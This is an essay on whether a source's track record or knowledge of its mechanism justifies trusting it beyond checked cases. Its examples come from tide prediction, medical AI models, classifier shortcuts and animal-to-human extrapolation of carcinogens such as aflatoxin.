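# Mechanism knowledge and track record as grounds for trusting a source beyond what has been checked

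## Two reasons to trust a source beyond what has been checked

People often rely on a source for answers they cannot check. A physician uses a risk score for a patient whose outcome won't be known for ten years, and a programmer accepts an AI model's assessment of more code than anyone will read. This trust can be supported by the source's record on questions that have been checked, or by an understanding of how the source arrives at its answers. Philosophers, medical researchers and people who study AI models disagree about how much trust each justifies, and about whether the understanding is anything more than another kind of record.

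Suppose a harbour has used the same tide predictor for twenty years, and its predicted heights have always been right to within a few centimetres. Then the port builds a breakwater across part of the entrance. The harbour master wants to know whether a ship with a deep keel can get in on a certain morning next March.

The record helps her up to a point, since two high waters and two low waters a day come to about 28,000 predictions over twenty years. But all of them were for a harbour without a breakwater, so they don't show whether a breakwater affects the accuracy of the predictions.

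An understanding of tides helps in a different way. According to Parker (2007), in *Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, a manual for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the motions of the earth, moon and sun determine the frequencies at which the water rises and falls. How the water moves through the particular ocean and bay determines how large each of these oscillations is at a given spot, and how late it arrives. Leaving out some corrections, a predictor adds the oscillations up:

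h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt − φᵢ)

Here h is the height of the water at time t, h₀ is the average level, and each ωᵢ is a frequency that comes from astronomy. The amplitudes Aᵢ and the lags φᵢ come from past measurements at that spot. A breakwater doesn't change the frequencies, so the harbour master can still trust the predictor about which week will bring the highest tides. It may well change the amplitudes and lags, so she has reason to doubt the exact height predicted for her morning in March. She also knows to put a gauge inside the breakwater and work out these constants again. Parker describes ways of doing this from as little as 15 or 29 days of data, though the results are less accurate. She can't get the new height from this general understanding alone.

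Real harbours do change like this. *Reconstructing over a century of changing tides*, an account of a study of 25 estuaries in Europe, Asia and North America, links a general increase in tidal range to dredging, land reclamation and the building of barriers. Talke and Jay (2020) report in *Changing Tides* that the largest changes occur inland and sometimes amount to metres. NOAA bases its official tide predictions on a 19-year reference period, and US Harbors' *The Difference Between Predicted and Observed Tide Heights* warns that they will run consistently high or low wherever dredging, or the opening or closing of an inlet, has shifted local water levels since then.

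Parker gives another example, in which the track record is misleading. High river flow reduces the range of the tide, so an analyst who fits the constants to measurements from a period of high flow will predict high waters that are too low for the rest of the year. Checking predictions against those same months would not reveal the error, but anyone who knows about the river can foresee the error and its direction.

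### Sources, records and mechanisms

A *source* is anything whose outputs people take as true, such as a person, a formula, an instrument or an AI model. Its *track record* is the count of its right and wrong outputs on cases where someone found out the truth. Its *reliability* is its tendency to be right over a stated range of cases. The range matters because the same tide predictor may be highly reliable for the old harbour and unreliable for the new one.

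A system's *mechanism* is its parts, what they do, and how they are arranged to produce its output. Philosophers have proposed many similar definitions. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) quote four of them in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* and conclude that the choice makes no difference to whether knowledge of mechanisms helps with prediction. But it matters which mechanism the harbour master knows about. Before computers, NOAA's predecessors ran the tidal sum on large brass machines, with dozens of pulleys and gears to represent the separate oscillations. A mechanic could know every gear in such a machine without knowing that a breakwater was a problem. To see that, he would also have to know what the gears stood for and what in the world kept their settings correct.

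A source is *opaque* when its users do not know the steps that lead to its outputs, so opacity depends on the user. A tide table is opaque to most holiday sailors but quite transparent to an oceanographer. Howick and colleagues similarly use the phrase "black box" for the controlled clinical trial, which compares treated and untreated patients and leaves out how the treatment works.

*Extrapolation* means carrying a finding from the cases studied to cases that may differ in ways that matter. The *study system* is whatever the investigators examined, and the *target* is what they want a conclusion about. These terms come mostly from work on cause and effect. If investigators find that a chemical gives rats cancer, for example, the rats are the study system and people might be the target. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel defines extrapolation as "transferring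 causal generalizations from one context to another when homogeneity cannot be presumed". In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) finds two meanings in that definition, generalising from a sample to the larger population it came from and generalising to populations or settings unlike any in the study. Russo suspects that the two may need different tools.

The same terms apply to trusting a source. The questions that somebody could check are the study system, the questions that nobody can check are the target, and the finding to carry over is that the source gets things right. This case is harder than most because the two groups of questions usually differ in other ways too. For example, forecasts for next week are easier to check than forecasts for the next century, and they are also easier to make.

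An extrapolation needs stronger assumptions when its conclusion is more specific. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) analyses extrapolation as an inference from evidence about a population A to a conclusion about a population B, using assumptions about how A and B are related and further evidence for those assumptions. A and B may be the same individuals at different times, as in the harbour master's case. On Khosrowi's account, it takes less to conclude that a treatment which had some effect in A will have some effect in B than to estimate the size of the effect in B after allowing for the differences. Similarly, it is easier to argue that the old predictor still beats guesswork in the new harbour than to say how many centimetres out it will be.

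### What a clean record shows

A source that has been right in all n of n cases could still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. If each case is an independent draw with the same chance of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence range is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, that upper end is about 3/n.

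Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. They give the rule for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%. For a source with 3,000 successes and no failures, the bound is 0.1%.

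All of this assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the old ones did. Suppose instead that one new case in ten is of a kind that the record never sampled. For the nine familiar cases in ten, the bound of 0.1% still holds. For the tenth, the record gives no bound at all, and the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The bound for the whole mixture is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

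which is about a hundred times worse. Further successes of the old kind hardly help, because even three million of them would leave the bound at 10%. The true rate may of course be far lower, but the record gives no grounds for saying so.

If a tenth of the cases are of a kind that never appeared among 3,000 earlier ones, something must have changed in how the cases arise, because the odds against this happening by chance are a number with more than a hundred digits. The change could be a new breakwater, a new group of patients or a new use for an AI model. The rule of three therefore applies to generalisation in Russo's first sense, from a sample to the population it was drawn from, but not in the second.

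The checks may also not be independent. If they were, the tide predictor's 28,000 successes would put an upper bound of about 0.01% on its failure rate, but fourteen high-water predictions for the same harbour in the same week, made from the same constants, are hardly separate tests.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the failure in question is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for safety tests in which testers send an AI model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. If a test of 520 prompts, the size of a set called AdvBench, produces no harmful answers, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. It favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is barely evidence. In these cases more prompts would help, at least until running them becomes absurdly expensive. But Kaur separately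 requires that the test prompts represent the ones the model will receive in use.

### Simple induction

The easiest policy is to assume that a finding holds in new cases unless there is a specific reason not to. Steel calls this simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, another review of Steel's book, Trott allows that it may have its place, since people have to start somewhere. Howick and colleagues name two medical researchers, Iain Chalmers and Mark Petticrew, who seem to recommend it.

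The problem is that people can only take account of a reason against carrying a finding over if they know about it. A harbour master who has never heard that the shape of a harbour affects its tides has no reason to doubt the predictor after the breakwater goes up. The rule therefore allows her to rely on it completely, but doesn't allow an oceanographer looking at the same table to do so. Trott concludes more generally that simple induction makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least about the study system and the target. Also, once a difference comes to light, the default no longer applies, and the rule gives no guidance on whether any part of the finding still holds.

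A treatment or health programme that works for one group can fail or do harm in another. Howick and colleagues cite the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. They also describe a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave mothers and small children education, health care and extra food. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among the youngest children. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's biology was presumably much the same in both places, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law ran many of the households, and families often gave the food to other members instead of using it as an extra for the mothers and children.

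Nobody applies the rule without limits. Howick and colleagues remark that even its keenest supporters would not assume that a drug will do in people what it does in plants. They rely on some idea of which cases are similar enough, and in biology this is usually evolutionary relatedness. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, accept that relatedness makes a generalisation plausible in advance, but deny that it guarantees anything. One of their examples is a gene for a protein that matters at the junctions between nerve cells. A single-celled relative of animals has a recognisable version of this gene, but its protein sits in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. So a judgement of similarity needs support that simple induction does not supply.

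### Four views

There are four main views about what can justify trusting a source beyond what has been checked. On the *record view*, demonstrated performance justifies trust, whether or not anyone knows how the source works. This view is closely related to process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. On the *mechanism view*, knowing how a source works can justify extrapolations that its record cannot. Defenders of this view have to deal with what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, the problem that showing the study system resembles the target seems to need the very knowledge of the target that is missing. The *reduction thesis* is that mechanism knowledge is only the track records of *component regularities*, which are well-tested generalisations about how one part of a mechanism behaves. On the *joint-evidence view*, evidence of performance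 and evidence of mechanism each make up for the other's weakness. An example is the Russo–Williamson thesis, which Wilde and Parkkinen (2017), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, take to require both an established correlation and an established mechanism before anyone accepts a causal claim in medicine.

The views disagree about how to choose between two predictors with the same record. Suppose the harbour also has a neural network that learned from the gauge readings alone and has matched the first predictor for twenty years, but nobody has examined its inner workings. After the breakwater is built, a strict holder of the record view has no reason to prefer either predictor until new readings come in. Someone who holds the mechanism view has a reason to prefer the first, because the harbour master knows which parts of it still apply. A supporter of the reduction thesis can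 share that preference but explain it by the long track records of astronomy and the physics of water, which the first predictor draws on. On the joint-evidence view, the harbour master should still want some readings from inside the breakwater, in case something that nobody thought of is also at work.

They also differ on whether understanding the parts could ever be enough without a track record for the whole, and on how complete that understanding would have to be. The theory of tides is old and nearly complete, while knowledge of how most drugs work, or of what goes on inside a large neural network, has large gaps. Whether such partial understanding helps predict where a source will fail, beyond what the track record alone can do, is an empirical question.

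## The view that a good record is enough

On the record view, a harbour master can be justified in relying on a tide predictor that has always been right without having a theory of tides. The philosophical theory of process reliabilism supports this view. Goldman (1979) observed in *What Is Justified Belief?* that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who glimpses a distant mountain goat has less of it than someone who gets a good look from thirty yards. A reliable process can still err, so a justified belief can be false.

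The believer doesn't have to know any of this. A person may have had excellent evidence for a belief but forgotten the evidence, and so be unable to defend the belief. Goldman still counts it as justified because of how it came about.

Goldman too treats reliability as a tendency and not a tally, and leaves open whether that means the actual frequency of truths in the long run or also what would happen in realistic situations that never arise. He notes that people seldom separate the two, because they assume that the frequency they have observed will hold in both. The breakwater puts exactly this assumption in doubt. If the predictor is in fact reliable in the altered harbour, a reliabilist can call the harbour master's belief justified, but she has no way of telling from the theory whether it is. (Goldman himself counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so applying his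 theory to tide predictors or AI models is an extension.)

The verdict also depends on how broadly one describes the process. If the process is "using this predictor", it has twenty years of success, but if it is "using this predictor behind a new breakwater", it has no record. Goldman saw that a narrow enough description would fit only a single case, making the process either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and he had no exact rule for choosing a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the current one. The harbour master has good evidence of global reliability but needs evidence of local reliability. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, finds the same difficulty in comparing doctors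 with diagnostic software. The doctors might do better than the software across the whole population but worse among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a version of the record view against people who want medical AI systems to explain their recommendations. These people tend to picture an expert as something like a structural engineer, who can cite the loads, materials and tolerances behind her design for a bridge. London accepts this standard for bridges because engineers know the relevant causes fairly completely, but doctors usually don't have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. By the time London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century,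 and the reason it works was still uncertain.

A clinical trial can establish that a treatment works even if the theory that suggested it is wrong, so the finding is often better supported than the explanation. London also describes treatments that harmed patients because doctors trusted a plausible theory before anyone had tested it properly. He cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

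Doctors' judgement is opaque too. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in clinical trials in age, sex or other illnesses, and doctors allow for this in ways that their colleagues can't inspect and might not reproduce. An algorithm's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's.

London's moral argument is that errors hurt people. Suppose 10,000 people have a treatable cancer, and an opaque model would detect 95% of the cases and a transparent one 90%. A hospital that chose the transparent model would miss 500 more cancers. On London's view, the hospital should not choose it without good evidence of some benefit to patients that makes up for the missed cases.

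But London recommends trusting a system only within its record. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for conditions in which it fails, and trials should compare it with existing care before hospitals adopt it. The equivalent advice to the harbour master is to take new readings first. That is sensible if readings are quick and cheap, but it gives her no guidance if they aren't.

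### The pneumonia model

The standard objection to London's position comes from a mid-1990s project on deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Patients at low risk of dying are safer at home, since hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

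Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital treatment their risk is much higher than average, so a hospital that used the pattern to decide admissions would send home some of the people who most needed to be admitted.

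Nobody could read such rules from the neural networks, but the researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network would rate them as low risk too. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the model's weight for asthma and change it.

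The usual check of accuracy would not have exposed the problem. The patients kept back for testing had received ordinary care, so the asthmatics among them did well, and low risk scores for them counted as correct. Running a network in a hospital without acting on its scores would have given the same result, because the doctors would have gone on sending asthmatics to intensive care. The failures would have started only when the hospital began to act on the scores. Using the model would have changed the conditions it was tested under, whereas in the harbour the change came from the builders of the breakwater.

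London replies that the prediction was correct. Given the care that hospitals provided, asthmatics did have a lower risk of dying, and a hospital could use such a model to find patients who are likely to die under standard care and may need more. The model is wrong only when used to estimate how patients would fare without that care, and the data were unsuited to estimating this for any patient, since every outcome reflected some treatment. With fuller records of who received what, London argues, even a simple system would have learned that asthmatics who stay out of intensive care are at high risk. (This would require data on enough asthmatics who stayed out of it, and there may have been few.) He concludes that people should work out which questions a dataset can answer, test the model on the specific decision it will inform, and use it only for that decision. Caruana (2017) similarly warns,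 in slides for a talk on the case, that using data for purposes they were not designed for will always be risky.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a transparent model can be safe. But nobody could have worked out from the accuracy scores what these data were suitable for. That took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, and a readable rule that led people to consider it. Testing the model on the actual decision would also have meant letting it keep asthmatics out of hospital, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care to collect better data.

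The case also bears on how much accuracy transparency costs. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and, for ten selected pairs of features, a further term for the pair:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, β₀ is a baseline, and the x's are the patient's features. A doctor can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured map. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes it as equal to the best of the old neural networks on these data. The model again showed the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risks for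 patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

The fear of further hidden patterns was therefore reasonable, and by 2015 researchers could guard against them on this dataset with little or no loss of accuracy. London objects only to a blanket preference for transparent models, so he could accept preferring one here. The choice was harder in the 1990s, when the alternative was logistic regression.

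### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adapts Goldman's theory to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He contrasts this with justification by transparency, which requires showing the path inside the algorithm that led to the output. By reliability he means a propensity to be right, not merely a track record, so a reliable algorithm would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases if they arose.

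People can't observe a propensity directly, so Durán proposes three types of reliability indicator:

- *Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those on which developers trained and tested the model), and the past successes and failures of the methods used. Therac-25, a radiation machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses, failed on this count.
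- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers the expert knowledge, theories and causal structures that developers build into the algorithm.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers the debate, replication and further testing through which scientists and others come to accept or reject the algorithm and its results.

Durán illustrates the second type with BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. He imagines a twin system that arrives at the same drug by data analysis alone. Researchers should not believe the twin's answer until they have fitted it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. The real system represents known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, so its answer has more support from the start.

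Durán is also wary of relying on high accuracy alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so it had apparently not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the result could justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, economic circumstances and psychology, and Wu and Zhang built none of these into the network.

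Durán's main objection to the network is that nothing known about crime gives a reason to expect the shape of a face to reveal it. This is a judgement about mechanism, though about the causes of crime rather than the layers of the network. Someone who went by the record alone would have trouble rejecting the network on this ground. They could still ask for tests on more varied photographs, where Durán doubts it would stay as accurate.

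Durán interprets the asthma case similarly. He grants that the model was statistically accurate and had the first two types of indicator in its favour. Doctors found it unreliable because they expected a risk score to assume the same care for everybody, and he assigns this kind of mismatch to the third type. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) likewise treat past success as only one indicator among several when people and AI systems make predictions together. One of their reasons is that measuring success requires the true answers, which nobody has when the decision is made.

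### Models with the same test score

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone, which he calls a "brute inductive" ground, cannot justify trust in deep learning (machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers). The general record of deep learning is little help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts, and such a count would be poor evidence about any one model. A particular model has its own record on test data that its developers kept out of training, but training can yield many models that do equally well on the test and then behave differently in use. Duede cites a 2020 paper in which D'Amour and colleagues showed that this problem, called *underspecification*, leads to unstable and poor behaviour in practice.

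*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the pictures. Suppose a second classifier relies on the animal's shape. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, both classifiers can score 100%, and ten thousand more photographs of the same kind would leave them tied. But the first classifier would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, and the second would not. Someone who knows what each classifier relies on can choose between them before seeing such a photograph.

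A defender of the record view can answer that people should collect a better record, in this case by adding photographs of huskies in snow. London and Durán both recommend tests under varied conditions. But someone has to think of testing snow first, and very many other things might matter. Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set misses many kinds of them. A record also covers only one version of a model. Hatherley notes that retraining on new data, or even presenting the same data in a different order, can change a model substantially. After an update, a hospital's system may give a different diagnosis for the same symptoms.

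Duede then considers whether the grounds for trusting scientific instruments could also justify trust in deep learning. He thinks astronomers were justified in relying on telescopes before optics could explain them, because a physical process connected the image to the object and worked the same way whatever anyone believed about it. Trust in a computer simulation rests instead on equations and solution methods that scientists understand. A neural network has neither kind of support. Its output depends on a function it learned in training. Anyone can write that function down, but people generally don't know what principles it embodies or where those principles stop applying.

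Duede also thinks the grounds for trusting experts don't carry over to neural networks. A physicist may accept a theorem on the mathematician's reputation, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check. If a neural network has anything like reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in this way.

Duede's contrast with telescopes seems too sharp, because a network with fixed weights also computes the same function every time, as regularly as mercury expands in a thermometer. The more important difference may be how much testing it takes to find an instrument's limits. A thermometer responds to one quantity, so a few dozen readings could cover its whole range. No feasible number of photographs covers everything that an image classifier might be given. If so, the obstacle is a matter of degree, and a good record could justify trusting a model with few inputs and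 a narrow task, much as it did for early telescopes. Duede doesn't conclude that trust in deep learning is always unjustified, but he thinks it needs a new kind of justification. He suggests that methods for explaining how models behave, which he considered immature in 2022, may help to provide it.

### Rare but serious errors

Durán reports and answers an objection to reliabilism about algorithms that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised in a 2020 talk. Humphreys argued that an algorithm can be right almost always and still make an error so bad that people should stop regarding it as reliable. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán gives the example of software that has always identified the right suspects from their faces and then picks out an innocent person.

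Weighting errors by the harm they do answers part of this objection. Suppose one system errs in 1% of cases and does one unit of harm each time, while another errs in 0.1% of cases and does 100 units each time. The expected harm per case is 0.01 units for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the second is ten times as harmful although it makes a tenth as many errors. But a rare enough error may not appear in the record at all, as the rule of three implies.

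Other faults can't show up until conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch, in 1996. Its guidance software had failed to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer because the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The engineers had reused this part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, since the two rockets flew differently. An engineer who knew about the size limit and the new rocket's flight path could have predicted it.

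Durán replies with a set of rules for deciding when a serious error should end trust. If the error was a random glitch, the users were unlucky and can keep their opinion of the algorithm. They can check whether it was a glitch by running the algorithm again under similar conditions, because the same serious error is very unlikely to recur by chance. This excuse will seldom apply to a neural network with fixed weights and no randomness in its output, because it repeats nearly all its mistakes exactly.

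Durán's rule for systematic errors depends on what was wrong with the reliability indicators. Some indicators hold only under certain conditions. A face recogniser that measures the distances between eyes, nose, mouth and jaw may fail when people wear surgical masks, and users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers extend the method. Other indicators are incorrect, like the facial measurements in Wu and Zhang's network, and users should give them up when a better one becomes available. Sometimes the relevant indicator is missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases Durán relies on scrutiny by the people concerned, such as a doctor who checks the patient's history.

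Durán also doubts that a single serious error should always end trust. Baricitinib can make patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which is particularly dangerous for people with weak immune systems, but he thinks BenevolentAI remains reliable for other patients.

These are reasonable rules, but people mostly need some understanding to apply them in time. Users know to suspend trust when masks appear because they know that the software measures mouths and jaws; otherwise they would find out from a wrong identification. Doctors can limit the warning about baricitinib to certain patients because they know which of the body's defences the drug suppresses. Durán suggests that the Ariane 5 engineers needed a different indicator, based on whether the system could handle 64-bit numbers. But they had no reason to look for one before the launch unless they worked out what the software would do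 with the new rocket's velocity.

Durán can fairly answer that none of this requires anyone to trace the steps behind a particular output. A person can know what a face recogniser measures without following its calculations, and the doctors in the pneumonia project needed to know where asthmatics went, not the weights in the networks. London and Durán therefore make a good case that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm whose internal steps they don't know. But they don't show that a good record is enough, because the people in their own examples decide how far to rely on an algorithm by using what they know about how the data arose or what the right answer depends on. This is knowledge of how the source comes to be right, which is part of what the mechanism view requires.

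The record view is most convincing when new cases arise in the same way as the old ones, or when people can wait for new results. In other cases, its defenders can still appeal to the reduction thesis and argue that the background knowledge is trusted because of its own long record. This would concede that understanding matters, and the dispute would then be about what understanding consists of.

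## The view that knowing the mechanism supports extrapolation

People who know how a source comes to be right can judge whether the same process still applies when conditions change. But that knowledge comes from cases already studied, so it isn't obvious why it should extend further than a track record does. Steel's *Across the Boundaries* tries to explain this in detail for causal findings in biology and the social sciences. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, disagrees with Steel on some points but calls his method the best analysis of extrapolation so far.

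### The extrapolator's circle

Steel thinks an account of extrapolation has to explain how a finding can carry over from the study system to the target even though the two nearly always differ in ways that matter. It also has to explain how investigators can know that the study system is a suitable guide when they know little about the target, since they wouldn't need a guide if they knew a lot about it.

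Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sorts the differences that matter into three levels. Suppose that schooling affects test scores as follows:

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

Here Y is a pupil's score, X is the amount of schooling, W is the pupil's weekly hours of extra teaching, v stands for everything else, and c, b and g are constants. One more unit of schooling raises the score by b + gW. Two populations can differ in the values of W, in the constants, or in the basic structure of the mechanism, for example when a cause in one population has no effect in the other.

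Econometricians can correct for differences in W. With b = 2 and g = 1, for example, a unit of schooling adds 5 points where pupils get three hours of extra teaching, so it should add 3 points where they get one. But Khosrowi imagines a population in which classmates look down on pupils who need extra teaching, and these pupils lose confidence and do worse. If g is −1 there, a unit of schooling adds only 1 point instead of the predicted 3, and measuring W more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

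To rule out surprises like this, investigators need to know something about how the cause works in the target. That leads to the extrapolator's circle:

1. Investigators are justified in carrying a causal finding over to a target only if they know that the target resembles the study system in the respects that matter.
2. To know this, they must know how the cause works in the target.
3. Anyone who knows how the cause works in the target already knows whether the finding is true there.
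4. So extrapolation is either unjustified or unnecessary.

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks pressed this argument against animal research in the 1990s. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), they accept that experiments on animals are a good source of hypotheses about people. But they argue that using animals to test those hypotheses requires that there be no causally relevant differences between the animals and people. Researchers can be confident of that only after tests on people, and a main reason for experimenting on animals is to avoid such tests. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter of their book *Brute Science* (1996), they draw on the theory of evolution to examine the same use of animals.

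Different species can do the same job by different means. Cats, rats, pigs and people all get rid of phenol, a toxic compound, by attaching another molecule that makes it dissolve more easily in water. People attach sulphate to about 80% of it and glucuronic acid to 12%. Rats attach sulphate to 45% and glucuronic acid to 40%, while pigs are poor at attaching sulphate and cats are poor at attaching glucuronic acid. Even rats and mice, which are close relatives, gave the same result for only 70% of the chemicals that researchers had tested on both to see if they caused cancer.

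A natural reply is that animal tests have a good track record. The philosopher Ronald Giere had pointed out that about thirty substances definitely cause cancer in people, and that all of them cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks answer that in one set of tests rats also developed cancer from 19 out of 20 substances that probably don't cause it in people. On these figures, a dangerous substance is almost certain to give rats cancer, but a harmless one has a 95% chance of doing so too. A positive result is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely for a dangerous substance as for a harmless one. LaFollette and Shanks add that the known carcinogens may not be typical. If 24 of the thirty belonged to one family of chemicals, the record might show only that rats respond to that family much as people do.

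The circle can also arise for anyone who relies on a source beyond its track record. To show that the source is as reliable on the unchecked questions as on the checked ones, they would seem to need the answers to the unchecked questions, and if they had those answers, they would not need the source.

### How comparative process tracing works

Steel argues that investigators don't need to know the whole process in the target. In comparative process tracing, they first learn the mechanism in the study system by working out what signs each proposed stage should leave, preferably signs that nothing else would leave, and looking for them. They then use their background knowledge to pick out the stages where the two systems are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result. For a suspected carcinogen, one such stage is how the body breaks it down. They compare only those stages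 and treat the others as similar, usually because those have proved similar in other comparisons. A supporter of the reduction thesis would call this another track record.

Investigators can save further effort by comparing a late stage. Khosrowi represents Steel's reasoning with a chain in which C is the cause and Y is the outcome:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose the systems are likely to differ at Z and E, nobody can observe Z in the target, and any influence of C on Y must pass through E. Investigators can then look at E alone. If exposure to C changes E in the target as it does in the study system, either Z is similar in both or the difference at Z doesn't stop the influence from reaching E. If E doesn't change, there must be a relevant difference at E or before it, although the investigators won't know where.

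This shortcut can fail if C has another route to Y that bypasses E, because the comparison will miss that route. It can also fail if the last step, from E to Y, works differently in the two systems, because looking at E provides no evidence about that step.

LaFollette and Shanks had already raised a difficulty for any method that relies on shared parts. Suppose one species has a mechanism with parts a, b, c, d and e, and another has a, b, c, x and y. We can expect the shared parts to respond alike only if they don't depend on the parts that differ. Comparing a late stage partly solves this problem, because the state of E reflects the combined effect of all the earlier parts, but it doesn't help with interactions after E.

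Steel gives a theorem, which Russo summarises, about what such a comparison can establish. Suppose that X makes Y more likely in the study system, and that none of the routes from X to Y works against the others. (Contraceptive pills break the second condition, since they can cause blood clots directly but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too.) Then X makes Y more likely in the target population if and only if some of its members have the same mechanism with nothing blocking it. This conclusion is weak, because one such person in ten thousand would be enough to make it true. It gives the direction of the effect across the population, but not its size.

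### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a group of poisons that moulds produce on spoiled food. In experiments, aflatoxin caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Liver cancer is also more common among people exposed to aflatoxin, but many of them have hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. Giving people aflatoxin in a trial would be unethical, so researchers needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice.

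Eaton (2025) reviews about sixty years of research on how animals' bodies process aflatoxin B1, the most potent form. The body converts it from a nontoxic compound into a reactive, toxic one. Toxicologists call this first stage phase I. In phase II the body changes the products again, often by attaching other molecules to them, which can make them harmless.

In Steel's account, which Trott quotes, phase I is similar in mice, rats and people but happens faster in mice. In phase II, mice detoxify the poison extremely effectively, while rats and people don't. A researcher who looked only at phase I might have expected mice to get the most cancer.

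In the livers of living rats, the reactive product attaches to guanine, one of the four bases in DNA, forming complexes called DNA adducts. The affected cells have unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers found this kind of mutation in living rats and in several types of cell in a dish, including human cells. They also found it in active cancer-causing genes in rats exposed to aflatoxin, but not in unexposed rats.

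Researchers used rats to trace most of the process by which aflatoxin in food leads to a tumour. They then checked people, or human cells, at the stage where rats and mice differ and at the resulting damage to DNA. People resembled rats at both points, so researchers did not have to trace the whole process in people.

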